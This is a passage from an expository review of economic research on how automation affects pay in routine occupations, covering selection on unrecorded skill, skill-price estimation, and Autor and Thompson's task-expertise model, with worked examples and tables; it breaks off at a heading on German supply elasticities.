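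Studies of automation can make the opposite mistake. If women's share rose 10 percentage points more in occupations that were one standard deviation more routine, the British estimates imply that pay there would grow about 1.2 per cent less for reasons unrelated to machines. A regression of pay on routine tasks would attribute this slower growth to the tasks. Adjusting for workers' sex would not correct the error, because pay falls for men and women alike.

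## Selection on unrecorded skill and the price of labour

If mostly the slower bookkeepers leave an occupation, average pay can go up even though the schooling, age and sex of the workforce stay the same. The third premise, that average pay tracks the price of labour, therefore needs a further test. Economists start by splitting each worker's pay into two parts:

log wage of worker i in occupation j = π_j + s_ij

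Here π_j is the log of occupation j's skill price, its pay for one unit of skill, and s_ij is the log of worker i's skill in that occupation. Averaging over everyone in the occupation at two dates gives

change in average log wage = change in π_j + change in average s_ij

Suppose an employer pays bookkeepers 2 dollars for each account they reconcile. Fifty slower bookkeepers each reconcile 8 accounts an hour and earn 16 dollars, and fifty faster ones each reconcile 12 and earn 24, so the average is 20 dollars an hour. Software then lowers the price to 1.80 dollars, a cut of 10 per cent. If 40 of the slower bookkeepers leave, the remaining 60 earn 20.40 dollars on average, 2 per cent more than before. If 40 of the faster ones leave instead, the average after the same price cut is 15.60 dollars, a drop of 22 per cent.

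Neither part of the wage is directly observable, so every estimate of a skill price depends on assumptions about skill. Skill prices are still worth estimating because they respond more directly to demand than average pay does. In *Labor Market Polarization and Inequality*, for example, Erosa, Fuster and colleagues (2025) use changes in relative skill prices to measure changes in the relative demand for occupations' labour.

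### Who leaves a shrinking occupation

Most of this research uses a model of occupational choice based on a 1951 article by the economist A. D. Roy. In the Roy model, each person has a certain level of skill in every occupation and takes the job that pays them the most. A fast bookkeeper may still become a manager if managing pays better. When the price of bookkeeping falls, the people who leave are those who could already earn nearly as much elsewhere. Whether they are the better or the worse bookkeepers depends on how skills in different occupations are related, which the model alone doesn't determine.

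In *Taking Selection to Task*, Gottschalk, Green and Sand (2015) consider three ways that workers' skills in cognitive, routine and manual occupations could be related. If the skills are unrelated, the least skilled bookkeepers leave first when the price of their labour falls, because they have the least to lose. Average pay among the remaining bookkeepers therefore falls by less than the price of their labour.

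If one general ability matters in every occupation, but most in cognitive work, then occupations can be ranked by ability, with routine work in the middle. In one illustration, Michael Jordan would also be the best golfer, lawyer and carpenter. The most able routine workers move up to cognitive jobs and the least able move down to manual jobs. Because routine work loses people from both ends, its average pay can fall by more or less than the price of routine labour. The third possibility is that workers have a mixture of general and occupation-specific ability.

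Using German records, Böhm, von Gaudecker and Schran (2024) found in *Occupation Growth, Skill Prices, and Wage Inequality* that in every occupation, people who enter or leave earn less than those who stay. The detailed figures, from a 2022 version of the paper, cover men aged 25 to 54 who worked full-time in West Germany between 1985 and 2010. Men about to leave an occupation earned 16 per cent less than those who stayed, and new entrants earned 21 per cent less than men already there. This counts against a simple career ladder, in which people who leave low-paid occupations for better ones should have been among the best paid in their old jobs.

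Böhm and colleagues then compared men of the same age and broad level of education in the same year. This reduced the pay gap between entrants and incumbents by 38 per cent, but the gap between men who left an occupation and those who stayed by only about 6 per cent. Adjusting for recorded traits therefore leaves most of the difference between leavers and stayers unaccounted for.

### Following the same workers

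One way to hold ability constant is to measure how pay changes for the same person. *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2016) does this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. An earlier version (2011) used data from 1976 to 2007. The wage equation includes a constant for each worker in each type of occupation, as Bachmann and colleagues' German equation does, and controls for experience and other recorded traits. The estimated change in the price of routine labour is the change in pay that people in routine work still share after these adjustments.

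Cortes found strong evidence that ability affects which routine workers move, and a significant fall in the pay premium of routine occupations. In *The price of polarization*, Böhm (2020) estimates that, relative to routine work, the price of abstract work rose by about 30 per cent and that of manual work by about 15 per cent. Raw median wages for American men also show routine pay falling behind, so the decline doesn't come only from correcting for unrecorded skill. However, Böhm gives no raw averages from the same panel, so these figures don't show how much the correction adds.

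Over the long run, pay grew faster for workers who left routine jobs than for those who stayed. Average pay in routine occupations excludes these gains because the workers who left are now counted in other occupations.

Following the same workers over time doesn't separate the price of their labour from the skills they gain on the job, a problem that Bachmann and colleagues also faced. Skill grows at different rates in different jobs. Böhm and colleagues estimate that, if skill prices had stayed the same, a German man's pay would have risen between the ages of 25 and 34 by about 20 per cent in production, craft, service and care occupations, and by 50 per cent or more in managerial, professional, technical, sales and office occupations. Researchers who assumed equal skill growth would mistake managers' faster learning for a rise in the price of their labour and exaggerate the penalty for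 factory work.

To separate learning from prices, Böhm and colleagues assume that each occupation's skill price was constant from 1975 to 1984. Wage growth in those years then shows how fast men of each age gained skill in each occupation. They also assume that men of the same age in the same occupation learned at the same rate in later years. If the pay of 30-year-old machine operators grew by 2 per cent a year in the first decade and by 1 per cent a year afterwards, the estimated price fell by 1 per cent a year after the first decade. But if the price was already falling by 0.5 per cent a year in the first decade, it later fell by 1.5 per cent a year. Without the assumption of constant early prices, the estimates show only how much price growth sped up or slowed down.

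Across 120 occupations, employment growth between 1985 and 2010 was almost unrelated to growth in average pay. The number of machine operators fell by 51 per cent and the number of IT experts rose by 178 per cent, yet average pay rose by about 10 per cent in both occupations. When an occupation doubled in size, its skill price typically grew by about 11 log points more than in an occupation that stayed the same size, but the average skill of its workers grew by about 11 log points less, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Cavaglia and Etheridge found a similar contrast between skill prices and observed pay using broader occupational groups.

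Böhm and colleagues also measured the tasks of the 120 occupations with the German surveys that Pikos and Thomsen used. Average pay did not grow more slowly in more routine occupations, because their skill prices fell while the average skill of their workers rose. In terms of the basic regression, the slope for average pay was zero because a negative slope for prices and a positive slope for skill cancelled out.

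In production and craft occupations, the skill price was more than 5 per cent lower in 2010 than in 1985. As these occupations shrank, less skilled men left, which raised average skill by about 6 per cent. Managerial, professional and technical occupations grew and took in less skilled men, which lowered average skill there by about 3 per cent. Together, these shifts made pay in production and craft work, relative to managerial and professional work, about 9 percentage points higher than changes in skill prices alone would have.

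The German estimates don't show the same penalty for office work. The skill price in sales and office occupations rose modestly between 1985 and 2010, although it fell by about 5 percentage points after 2000. Many American studies, including those by Cortes and Böhm, put clerks and machine operators in one routine group, which could hide a difference between them.

About 40 per cent of the selection reflects age, since many of the people who enter or leave are young and have had less time to learn. The rest reflects differences in skill among men with the same experience. Some of those differences arise after people enter the occupation, as the men who stay tend to have gained more skill than expected. This accounts for about 23 per cent of the selection.

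Any method that relies on people who stay in an occupation can underestimate a fall in the price of their labour. If the price of machine operators' labour falls, the men who remain may be those whose skills have recently improved the most. Their pay holds up better than a typical operator's would, and the method attributes the difference to the price instead of to skill. Böhm and colleagues acknowledge that they don't adjust for changes in this kind of selection.

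Böhm and von Gaudecker (2021) examined how much the choice of method matters by applying several methods to simulated data designed to resemble the German records. When people rarely changed occupation, methods that modelled skill growth properly generally produced similar estimates. The methods' performance varied more when switching was common, as it is with many narrowly defined occupations.

### Comparing successive groups of young workers

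Gottschalk and colleagues doubt that the pay of established workers shows current prices at all. They grouped American men with no more than a high-school education by the year they turned 25 and tracked each group's pay. Groups that started on low pay in a bad period were still behind 20 years later. If employers set wages partly according to conditions when they hired someone, that person's pay will reflect a change in the price of labour late or only in part.

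They therefore compare people near the start of their careers in different years, using the Current Population Survey for 1984 to 2013. Their main sample is aged 18 to 30 and has at most five years of potential work experience. This avoids most of the delay but requires a different assumption, that the young people entering work in 2005 were as able, on average, as those who entered in 1990.

Among men of all ages, adjusting for age and education alone doubles the fall in routine pay over the whole period and turns a modest gain in manual pay into a loss. Routine work therefore looks worse paid in absolute terms, but not necessarily compared with manual work.

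For unrecorded ability, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose an occupation shrinks from 100 to 80 workers, and nobody new joins. We don't know which 20 left, but we can consider the extremes:

1. If the 20 lowest-paid workers left, the people who stayed had a high median wage at the start. Comparing it with the later median gives the lowest possible growth in the price.
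2. If the 20 highest-paid workers left, the people who stayed had a low median wage at the start. The same comparison gives the highest possible growth.

The Roy model can narrow the range. If skills in different occupations are unrelated, workers who leave an occupation should be less able than those who stay, so the price cannot have grown faster than the observed median wage. The table adds up the estimates for young men over shorter periods, in log points. One end of the range is usually the change in the median wage, adjusted for age and education.

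| Type of work and assumption about ability | Change in price, 1990–2000 | Change in price, 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, all three assumptions | +1 to +6 | −17 to −1 |
| Routine, one general ability | −3 to +1 | −36 to −12 |
| Routine, unrelated abilities | −6 to +1 | −26 to −12 |
| Routine, a mixture | −4 to +1 | −25 to +4 |

In the 1990s, adjusted median pay grew by about 1 point in both cognitive and routine work. If workers' abilities in the two kinds of work are unrelated, correcting for selection shows that the price of routine labour fell behind the price of cognitive labour by between 0 and 12 points.

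After 2000, the ranges are too wide to show whether the price of routine work fell relative to that of cognitive work. Adjusted median pay fell about 11 points more in routine work than in cognitive work, but the relative change in price could be anything from a 25-point loss for routine work to a 5-point gain. With a mixture of abilities, it isn't even clear whether the routine price fell. These ranges exclude sampling error, which would widen them further.

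The very large fall under the assumption of one general ability is partly an artefact of the recession that began in 2008. On the ladder, people without jobs come from the bottom of manual work. When unemployment rose sharply, the calculation therefore moved many routine workers into manual jobs to replace the newly unemployed, which exaggerated the selection among those who remained in routine work.

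Böhm also compares young workers in different years, but uses test scores to find people of similar ability. The data come from two American surveys that tested teenagers and young adults on mathematical, verbal and mechanical skills. The sample includes 3,054 men who were 27 between 1984 and 1992 and 1,207 who were 27 between 2007 and 2009. Men with high mathematical scores are more likely to do abstract work, and men with high mechanical scores are more likely to do routine work.

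Suppose men with one set of scores have a 60 per cent chance of doing abstract work and a 30 per cent chance of doing routine work, on average over the two periods. Men with another set have chances of 20 and 70 per cent. Both groups have a 10 per cent chance of doing manual work. If π_A is the price of abstract work and π_R the price of routine work, the difference in the two groups' wage growth should be

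0.4 × (change in π_A − change in π_R)

If wages grew by 10 log points more for the first group, the abstract price must have risen by 25 log points relative to the routine price. Böhm uses a regression to apply this reasoning to all combinations of scores.

The main estimate is that the price of abstract work rose by 25 log points relative to routine work, with a margin of error from about 1 to 49. Controlling for changes in the value of a degree and in the minimum wage barely changes this estimate.

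The correction makes a larger difference for manual work. Average manual pay fell in the test-score surveys and hardly rose in the larger Current Population Survey, so observed pay did not polarise across the three groups. The estimated manual price nevertheless rose by 33 log points relative to the routine price. This estimate is far too imprecise to show whether the relative price rose or fell, as its margin of error runs from a fall of about 45 log points to a rise of about 110.

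Polarising prices don't always produce U-shaped wage growth across the pay distribution. When the price of manual work rises, some manual workers overtake routine workers who used to earn slightly more. Pay at a given point in the lower half of the distribution may then change little, because different people are now at that point. Böhm therefore regards prices as a better test of routine-biased technological change than the shape of the wage distribution.

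### Assumptions that divide the estimates

The American studies agree more about abstract work than about manual work. Cortes and Böhm both estimate that routine prices fell well behind abstract prices, and the ranges for the 1990s allow for a smaller fall. The studies differ over when this happened. Gottschalk and colleagues find some polarisation in the 1990s, followed by declines in all three types of work after 2000. Böhm compares only the start and end of a period of about 20 years, so the estimates can't show whether the gap stopped growing partway through.

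The result for manual work depends on what is assumed about people's preferences for things besides pay. Cortes found that workers who moved from routine to manual jobs initially took a significant pay cut, which is hard to explain if everyone chooses the best-paid job. Böhm therefore allowed for other attractions, such as convenient hours. If everyone values these equally, the estimated rise in the manual price relative to the routine price grows to 51 log points. If people's tastes differ, the estimates range from a fall of 8 log points to a rise of 28, depending on the controls, and are far from statistically significant.

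Estimates of the price of labour also depend on whether later generations brought the same skills to their jobs. Böhm assumes that men with the same test scores were equally skilled in both periods, and supports this by showing that the scores hardly changed. Suvorova allows the skill of manual workers to differ between generations, and concludes that the price of labour fell in both routine and manual work, while the relative pay of manual workers rose because later generations were more skilled. On this view, the improvement in manual pay is not evidence of routine-biased technological change. The two disagree about how much of a pay rise comes from price and how much from skill, so more precise data on average wages would not resolve the question.

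Estimates can also change with the age of the workers studied. Some economists prefer to measure prices using the pay of workers aged around 50, whose skills have mostly stopped growing. When Gottschalk and colleagues tried this, they found that cognitive prices fell rapidly before 2000, when most researchers think technology raised the value of cognitive work. They rejected the result because older workers' pay reflects conditions from years earlier. But young workers' pay is also an imperfect measure, because one generation may accept lower starting wages than another in return for more training. The choice of age mattered less in Germany, where Böhm and colleagues found a similar relation between prices and employment when they assumed that skill growth stops at 45.

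All these methods assign each occupation a single price. *Skill Prices, Occupations, and Changes in the Wage Structure* (Roys and Taber, 2019) studies American men with low skills. In its model, each worker has several skills, occupations use those skills differently, and technology can affect some occupations and some parts of the skill distribution more than others. Roys and Taber combine O*NET ratings with wages from the Current Population Survey and from the same two surveys of young people that Böhm used.

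According to Böhm and colleagues, Roys and Taber found only a very small correlation between growth in an occupation's employment and growth in its pay. That result is based on observed wages, so it doesn't show how much worse routine work would look after correcting for selection. Roys and Taber's model shows why a single correction for each occupation may not be enough. If software lowers the value of fast, accurate arithmetic but raises the value of dealing with clients, one bookkeeper's skills can lose value while those of another in the same office gain it.

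Gottschalk and colleagues partly check for selection on unrecorded skill by measuring the spread of wages within each type of work. For young men in cognitive jobs, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles changed little before 2000. With an adjustment for selection on a single general ability, the gap in routine jobs widened after 2000. They infer that ability came to matter more for pay within routine work, and that the basic price of routine labour fell further than the change in median pay suggests.

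## Why automation can raise pay in a routine occupation

Even if average pay tracks the price of an occupation's labour, automation lowers that pay only if it makes the remaining work less valuable. The fifth premise is that it does, but Autor and Thompson reject this as a general rule. They argue that pay depends on whether machines take over the occupation's easier or harder tasks.

The main example compares accounting clerks, a group that includes bookkeepers, with stock and inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and compiled tables, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and computed prices. Computers took over much of this work in both occupations, but pay and employment then moved in opposite directions.

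| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks | All US occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 (millions) | 1.62 | 0.538 | |
| Employment, 2018 (millions) | 1.11 | 1.48 | |
| Change in employment (%) | −32 | +175 | +49 |
| Hourly pay, 1980 ($) | 13.07 | 14.30 | |
| Hourly pay, 2018 ($) | 18.17 | 12.43 | |
| Change in pay (%) | +39 | −13 | +20 |

The dollar figures are adjusted for inflation. They are geometric means, calculated from average log wages, so they are lower than ordinary averages. The figures for all occupations come from lecture slides by Autor and Thompson. In 1980 inventory clerks earned about 9 per cent more than accounting clerks, but by 2018 they earned about a third less.

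*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) attributes the difference to the kind of task computers removed. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left people with complex reconciliations and problem solving. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left workers mainly with counting and stocking.

Suppose an index gives both occupations the same high routine score. Their pay rose by an average of 21 log points, weighted by 1980 employment, which is close to the 18 log points for all occupations. The basic regression would find almost no routine penalty, even though pay rose by 33 log points in one and fell by 14 in the other.

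### How expertise limits entry

In Autor and Thompson's model, each task requires a level of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise of 0.6 can do every task up to 0.6 and none above it. Each occupation combines expert tasks, up to its own maximum level of expertise, with generic tasks that almost anyone can do, such as greeting customers.

Workers must do every task in their occupation that machines don't do. Autor and Thompson give the example of professionals who file their own travel claims, because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. If an occupation's hardest task requires expertise of 0.6, anyone with less therefore can't work in it, even if easy tasks fill most of the day. In earlier task models, tasks aren't bundled into occupations, so each task goes to the group of workers with a comparative advantage in it.

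In the model, automation starts with the least expert tasks and moves upwards. In an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.6, it has these effects:

1. Machines learn to do tasks up to 0.3. Workers spend their time on the remaining tasks and produce more, but nobody with expertise below 0.6 can enter. Pay rises.
2. Machines reach 0.6. Only generic tasks remain, so anyone can do the job. People move in from other unskilled occupations until pay falls to the level there, and employment jumps.
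3. Machines take over still harder tasks in other occupations. Generic pay slowly rises as the whole economy becomes more productive, and some workers leave for occupations that have opened up more recently.

The same machines can therefore raise pay in one occupation and lower it in another. When automation reaches 0.3, it raises pay in the occupation at 0.6 but lowers it in an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.3, because it removes the barrier to entry there.

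Automation need not follow this order. Autor and Thompson point out that Amazon's inventory systems first removed the more expert parts of warehouse work. If robots now take over the physical tasks, the remaining jobs may become fewer, more technical and better paid.

The model assumes that demand for an occupation's output is elastic, meaning that if its price falls 10 per cent, customers buy over 10 per cent more. If demand were not elastic, accounting clerks could have lost jobs simply because software let fewer people do all the accounting that firms wanted. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this alternative explanation is plausible.

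Autor and Thompson's predictions for the data go beyond their formal model. In the model, the hardest task is always automated last, so the entry requirement never rises. Employment in an occupation that loses only easy tasks stays constant, and falls only relative to occupations that have just opened up. The entry requirement has to rise to explain the large fall in the number of accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson therefore use the average expertise of an occupation's tasks instead of the maximum, and expect removing easy tasks to shrink the pool of qualified workers. Their regressions test this broader idea more than they test the model.

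### Scoring expertise from word use

Autor and Thompson measure expertise using the words in official job descriptions. Specialists often have short names for things they discuss frequently and other people rarely mention. An economist can say "elasticity" to a colleague but needs a whole phrase to explain it to anyone else. A task that is hard to describe without such words probably requires specialised knowledge.

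The score starts from a published guide to word frequency in school and college texts:

frequency index = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

Here U is how often a word occurs per million words, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. "Elasticity" gets a low U because it is rare and occurs mainly in economics. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but writers use it in many fields, so the adjustment lowers its U less. Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100 so that higher scores mean more expertise. "Color" has an index of 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so their expertise scores are 39.0 and 69.5. A gap of 10 points means one word is ten times rarer than the other.

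They average the scores over the words in each task and over the tasks in each occupation. They then rescale the results to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across occupations in 1980.

The scores predict pay reasonably well. An occupation with one standard deviation more expertise paid 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 log points more in 2018. With controls for workers' education, the differences were 14 and 17 log points. A smaller check used a 2008 survey in which 1,295 people described their duties in their own words. Among people in the same detailed occupation with similar education and experience, those who described more expert tasks earned slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

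Some scores are clearly wrong. Mopping requires little expertise but scores high because "mop" is a rare word in the guide. Autor and Thompson partly correct such cases with a list of 3,000 words that most ten-year-olds know. Managers' descriptions score too low because they use vague phrases such as "prepare plans." Among managerial occupations, a higher score is associated with lower pay.

Obsolete machinery is a bigger problem for measuring change. In the slides by Autor and Thompson, operating punchcard tabulating machines scores 11.3, while monitoring aircraft arrivals and departures scores 4.2. The names of old machines are probably rare because few people still use the machines. When such a task disappears, the occupation appears to lose a lot of expertise, even if the work was simple. If pay in that occupation was falling for other reasons, the error would make the theory look more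 accurate than it is.

### Matching tasks between 1977 and 2018

Autor and Thompson compare the tasks listed for each occupation in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 edition of O*NET. Because the two catalogues rarely describe a task in the same words, they use an OpenAI language model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get lists that are close together. A task counts as retained if the other catalogue has a task for the same occupation within a distance of 0.95. They chose this cut-off after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

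They then calculate two changes in each occupation's expertise:

change from removal = average of retained tasks in 1977 − average of all tasks in 1977

change from addition = average of all tasks in 2018 − average of retained tasks in 2018

Suppose an accounting clerk in 1977 has four tasks, with invented scores of 2 for filing, 3 for arithmetic, 7 for tracing discrepancies and 8 for handling unusual accounts. The average is 5. If software removes filing and arithmetic, the average rises to 7.5. An inventory clerk who tracks stock (6), calculates prices (6), counts boxes (2) and stocks shelves (2) has an average of 4. If software removes tracking stock and calculating prices, the average falls to 2.

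Each calculation uses descriptions from only one catalogue, so a retained task doesn't appear to become more expert just because O*NET uses rarer words. But the calculation depends on classifying the tasks correctly. For file clerks, the method counts entering data with a keypunch as a removed task and entering data into a computer as an added one. Removing tasks raised file clerks' expertise by 0.23 standard deviations and adding tasks lowered it by 0.28, a net loss of 0.05. If the method had treated the two kinds of data entry as one task, the net loss might have become a gain.

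### Pay and employment in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson estimate an equation of this form for 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018:

change in log pay = a + β₁ × change in expertise + β₂ × change in number of tasks + occupational group + error

The change in the number of tasks is the share of 2018 tasks that are new minus the share of 1977 tasks that disappeared. Because the equation includes a term for occupational group, it compares accounting clerks mainly with other clerical workers. All changes are per decade, so the slopes also apply roughly to changes over the whole period. A second equation replaces pay with employment.

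| Change in an occupation's tasks | Pay (log points) | Employment (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8 | −5.1 |
| Number of tasks grows by 10 percentage points | +3.3 | +14.3 |

All four estimates are statistically significant. More tasks are associated with higher pay and more jobs, as expected if employers want more of an occupation's work. More expertise is associated with higher pay but fewer jobs, as expected if fewer people are qualified. Pay rose both when occupations lost inexpert tasks and when they gained expert ones.

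But changes in expertise explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth that remains after allowing for the other terms. The changes were also mostly small. In clerical occupations, average expertise rose by about 0.12 standard deviations over the period, which implies a pay gain of about 2 log points. Accounting clerks' pay grew by 15 log points more than average, so expertise would explain most of that difference only if it had risen much more for them than for clerical workers in general.

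These equations don't show why tasks changed, so Autor and Thompson also test whether the tasks an occupation had in 1977 predict its later pay.

### What happened when routine tasks disappeared

For this test, a language model (GPT-4.1) classified every task as routine, abstract or manual. Autor and Thompson agreed with 89 of its classifications in a sample of 100 tasks. They then calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all of its 1977 routine tasks. In the example above, the first two tasks in each job are routine, so removing them raises the accounting clerk's average expertise by 2.5 and lowers the inventory clerk's by 2.

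The test covers 300 occupations. It has to leave out typists, mail carriers and bank tellers because their tasks were all routine. In the comparison within broad groups, 173 occupations had a predicted gain in expertise and 127 had a predicted loss. Pay grew about 5 log points more for each standard deviation of predicted gain, and about 5 less for each standard deviation of predicted loss.

The test also finds that pay grew more slowly in more routine occupations when the predicted change in expertise was the same. A routine share 50 percentage points higher went with pay growth about 5 log points lower over the whole period.

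To see when these effects would cancel out, let q be the slope for the routine share and k the slope for the predicted change in expertise in a regression that includes both. As with fixed task scores, a regression that omits the predicted change in expertise estimates q + k × d, where d is the slope from regressing that change on the routine share. Autor and Thompson estimate q at −0.103 and k at 0.053, so the basic regression would show no penalty if d were about 1.9. The most routine occupations would then have gained enough expertise to make up for their lost tasks.

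In their data, however, leaving out expertise makes the penalty slightly larger, at −0.129. This implies that d is about −0.5, so more routine occupations tended to have a slightly worse predicted change in expertise. The two opposite effects help explain why pay rose in some routine occupations and fell in others, but they do not eliminate the average penalty, at least among occupations in the same broad group.

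The causal interpretation also has problems. Each standard deviation of predicted change in expertise was associated with a measured change of only 0.039 standard deviations, but with 5.3 log points more pay. If the predicted change were linked to pay only through expertise, a one-standard-deviation increase in expertise would have to raise pay by about 136 log points, nearly eight times the direct estimate of 17.5. Errors in measuring how expertise changed could explain part of the gap by shrinking the direct estimate. Pay in occupations with expert non-routine tasks in 1977 may also have risen later for other reasons, such as growing demand for educated workers.

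The evidence that routine tasks disappeared also depends on how one counts them. Their share of all listed tasks fell from 50 to 32 per cent, but only from 42 to 36 per cent when Autor and Thompson give more weight to larger occupations. With this weighting, routine tasks make up 46 per cent of the tasks removed, not much more than their share of all tasks in 1977.

Predicted changes in expertise have no clear relation to employment across the 300 occupations. The expected negative relation appears only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations in which employment collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operators. They say these cases violate their assumption that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do. But these are probably also among the most automated occupations, so the model may be unreliable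 when machines take over nearly all of a job. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), Klein Teeselink and Carey found in job postings from 39 countries that only expertise-lowering automation predicted wage stagnation and job loss. This supports the theory's prediction about pay but contradicts its prediction about employment.

### Better-paid work or different workers

Rising pay and falling employment could also mean that the less skilled accounting clerks left, and not necessarily that the remaining work became more valuable. The theory allows for some of this, since stricter requirements should exclude some people.

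Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in what occupations pay from changes in who works in them, using the wage adjustment in *New Frontiers*. Their results suggest that both contributed, but they say the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the two with confidence. In Germany, pay rose for men who stayed in occupations with growing cognitive work. This is some evidence that the work itself can become more valuable, though those men may also have gained skill.

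### Unique and widely shared tasks

Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon propose another reason why losing tasks can raise or lower pay. They measure how many other occupations include each task, instead of how much expertise it requires. If many occupations share the same tasks, employers may find it easier to replace one kind of worker with another, which weakens workers' bargaining power.

They use the same two catalogues and the same wage data as Autor and Thompson, for 302 occupations. Their measure of occupational uniqueness is

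uniqueness = −(average number of other occupations that include each task) / (number of occupations)

Suppose an occupation has four tasks. Three appear nowhere else, and the fourth appears in 30 of 300 occupations. On average, each task appears in 7.5 other occupations, so uniqueness is −7.5/300, or −0.025. Losing the shared task raises uniqueness to 0, while losing one of the unique tasks lowers it to about −0.033, even though the number of tasks falls by one in both cases.

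Expertise and uniqueness don't always go together. Counting bananas may be specific to one occupation but requires little expertise. Many jobs involve interpreting statistics, which does require expertise. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon don't include expertise in their regressions, so they can't show whether uniqueness matters apart from expertise.

The table shows their estimates in log points for the whole period from 1980 to 2018, comparing occupations within the same broad group. Adjusted pay again uses the correction from *New Frontiers*.

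| Change in an occupation's tasks | Actual pay | Adjusted pay |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness rises by one standard deviation | +25.7 (not significant) | +37.2 |
| 10 points more tasks new to the occupation | +0.2 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) |
| 10 points more tasks new to the whole economy | +1.1 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| 10 points more tasks that disappeared from the whole economy | −0.6 | −0.3 |

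The paper marks the first estimate as significant at the 5 per cent level, but its standard error of 15.2 is too large for that. The estimate for adjusted pay is much clearer and corresponds to a pay rise of about 45 per cent. The link therefore probably doesn't exist just because occupations that became more unique hired better-educated or older people. As with Autor and Thompson's results, it could still reflect skills that the census doesn't record.

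Changes in who works in an occupation matter more for tasks that are new to the whole economy. About three-quarters of the association between these tasks and actual pay comes from the part of pay predicted by workers' traits. Occupations that gained such tasks came to employ people who typically earn more, while pay for the same kind of worker changed little.

Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon also separate unique tasks from those that other occupations share. Two results for adjusted pay are statistically clear when one regression includes all the measures. Pay grew less in occupations that lost unique tasks, and it also grew less in occupations that gained shared tasks. Losing shared tasks is associated with higher adjusted pay in a simpler regression, but the association disappears when the regression includes the other measures.

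The sizes of these last estimates are not credible. Taken literally, they mean that a 10-point rise in the share of newly added shared tasks is associated with 64 per cent lower adjusted pay. The paper's formulas for these shares also sometimes divide the number of tasks in one year by the total for another. The signs of the estimates are therefore more informative than their sizes.

### Where the two studies disagree

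Autor and Thompson find that pay rises with the number of tasks in an occupation. When they include added and removed tasks as separate terms, a 10-point larger share of new tasks is associated with about 5.5 log points more pay. A 10-point larger share of removed tasks is associated with 2.3 log points less, but that estimate is not statistically significant. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon find almost no link between pay and the number of tasks added to or removed from a single occupation. They find a link only for tasks that are new to the whole economy or have disappeared from it.

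The disagreement about removed tasks may be partly due to units. When Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon count only changes within an occupation, their estimate for removed tasks is statistically significant, yet both the estimate and its standard error round to 0.000. That would be odd if the variable were a share between 0 and 1, which suggests that it is on a different scale. Their estimate for added tasks doesn't have this problem, but it is still far smaller than Autor and Thompson's.

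Controlling for expertise doesn't explain the difference either, because Autor and Thompson find a similar effect of added tasks without that control. The two studies use the same wage data and nearly the same occupations, so the difference probably comes from how they select and match the task descriptions.

Autor and Thompson use only job titles with employment data, which number 3,810 in the older catalogue. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon use descriptions for 12,374 detailed occupations. They also use a language model (GPT-4.1 Mini) to distinguish four cases that Autor and Thompson's distance rule can't: a task still exists under another description, has become part of a broader task, has split into several tasks or has disappeared.

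The choice matters because the *Dictionary* is more detailed than O*NET, with 114,873 task entries to O*NET's 20,024. One *Dictionary* entry describes reading a work order to find the tolerances for a tube and the right electric coil for inspecting it. The closest O*NET task is reading work orders to determine processes, tools and materials. If a matching rule fails to connect the two, the *Dictionary* task counts as lost. Because its description is full of rare words, the occupation then appears to have lost expertise, although the worker may still be doing the same job.

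Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon use a language model to judge the matches and instruct it to label an old task as declined only if automation, obsolescence or a similar change could plausibly explain its absence. The measure of removed tasks therefore partly reflects assumptions about automation embedded in the language model. They also warn in the instructions that O*NET lists representative tasks, not everything people do, so a missing description doesn't prove that the work has disappeared.

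Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon get similar results when they change the cut-off for treating descriptions as very similar or use a different model to match tasks. Autor and Thompson find that occupations with more new tasks also gained more new job titles in a separate census index, which suggests that their measure captures some real additions. That check doesn't cover removed tasks, which matter most for measuring automation.

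## Labour supply, bargaining and workplace power

Software can make an occupation's work less valuable without lowering its pay much. The fourth premise, that lower demand reduces pay, depends on how easily people can leave the occupation and on how employers and unions set wages.

### How a fall in demand affects pay and jobs

Labour demand is the number of workers employers want at a given wage, and labour supply is the number of people who want the work. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which supply grows when the wage rises by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which demand grows when the wage falls by 1 per cent. For small changes, all in per cent:

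change in demand = demand shift − demand elasticity × wage change

change in supply = supply elasticity × wage change

The demand shift is the change employers would make if the wage stayed the same. In a competitive market the wage adjusts until the two changes are equal, which gives

wage change = demand shift ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

employment change = supply elasticity × wage change

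Suppose software lowers the demand for bookkeepers by 20 per cent, and the demand elasticity is 1.

| Supply elasticity | Change in pay (%) | Change in employment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (people leave easily) | −4 | −16 |
| 0.5 (people have few alternatives) | −13.3 | −6.7 |

The fall in demand is the same in both cases, but the pay loss is more than three times as large when people have few alternatives. If people could change occupation freely, the supply elasticity would be infinite and pay would not fall. The wage bill falls by about 20 per cent in both cases, so it is a better guide to demand here than pay alone. It tracks demand exactly only when the demand elasticity is 1.

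Supply can also shift if young people avoid a declining occupation. If 10 per cent fewer people want the work at any given wage, pay in the first case falls by only 2 per cent, half as much as it would have without the supply shift, and employment falls by 18 per cent. Someone looking only at pay would therefore underestimate the effect.

### Supply elasticities in 120 German occupations

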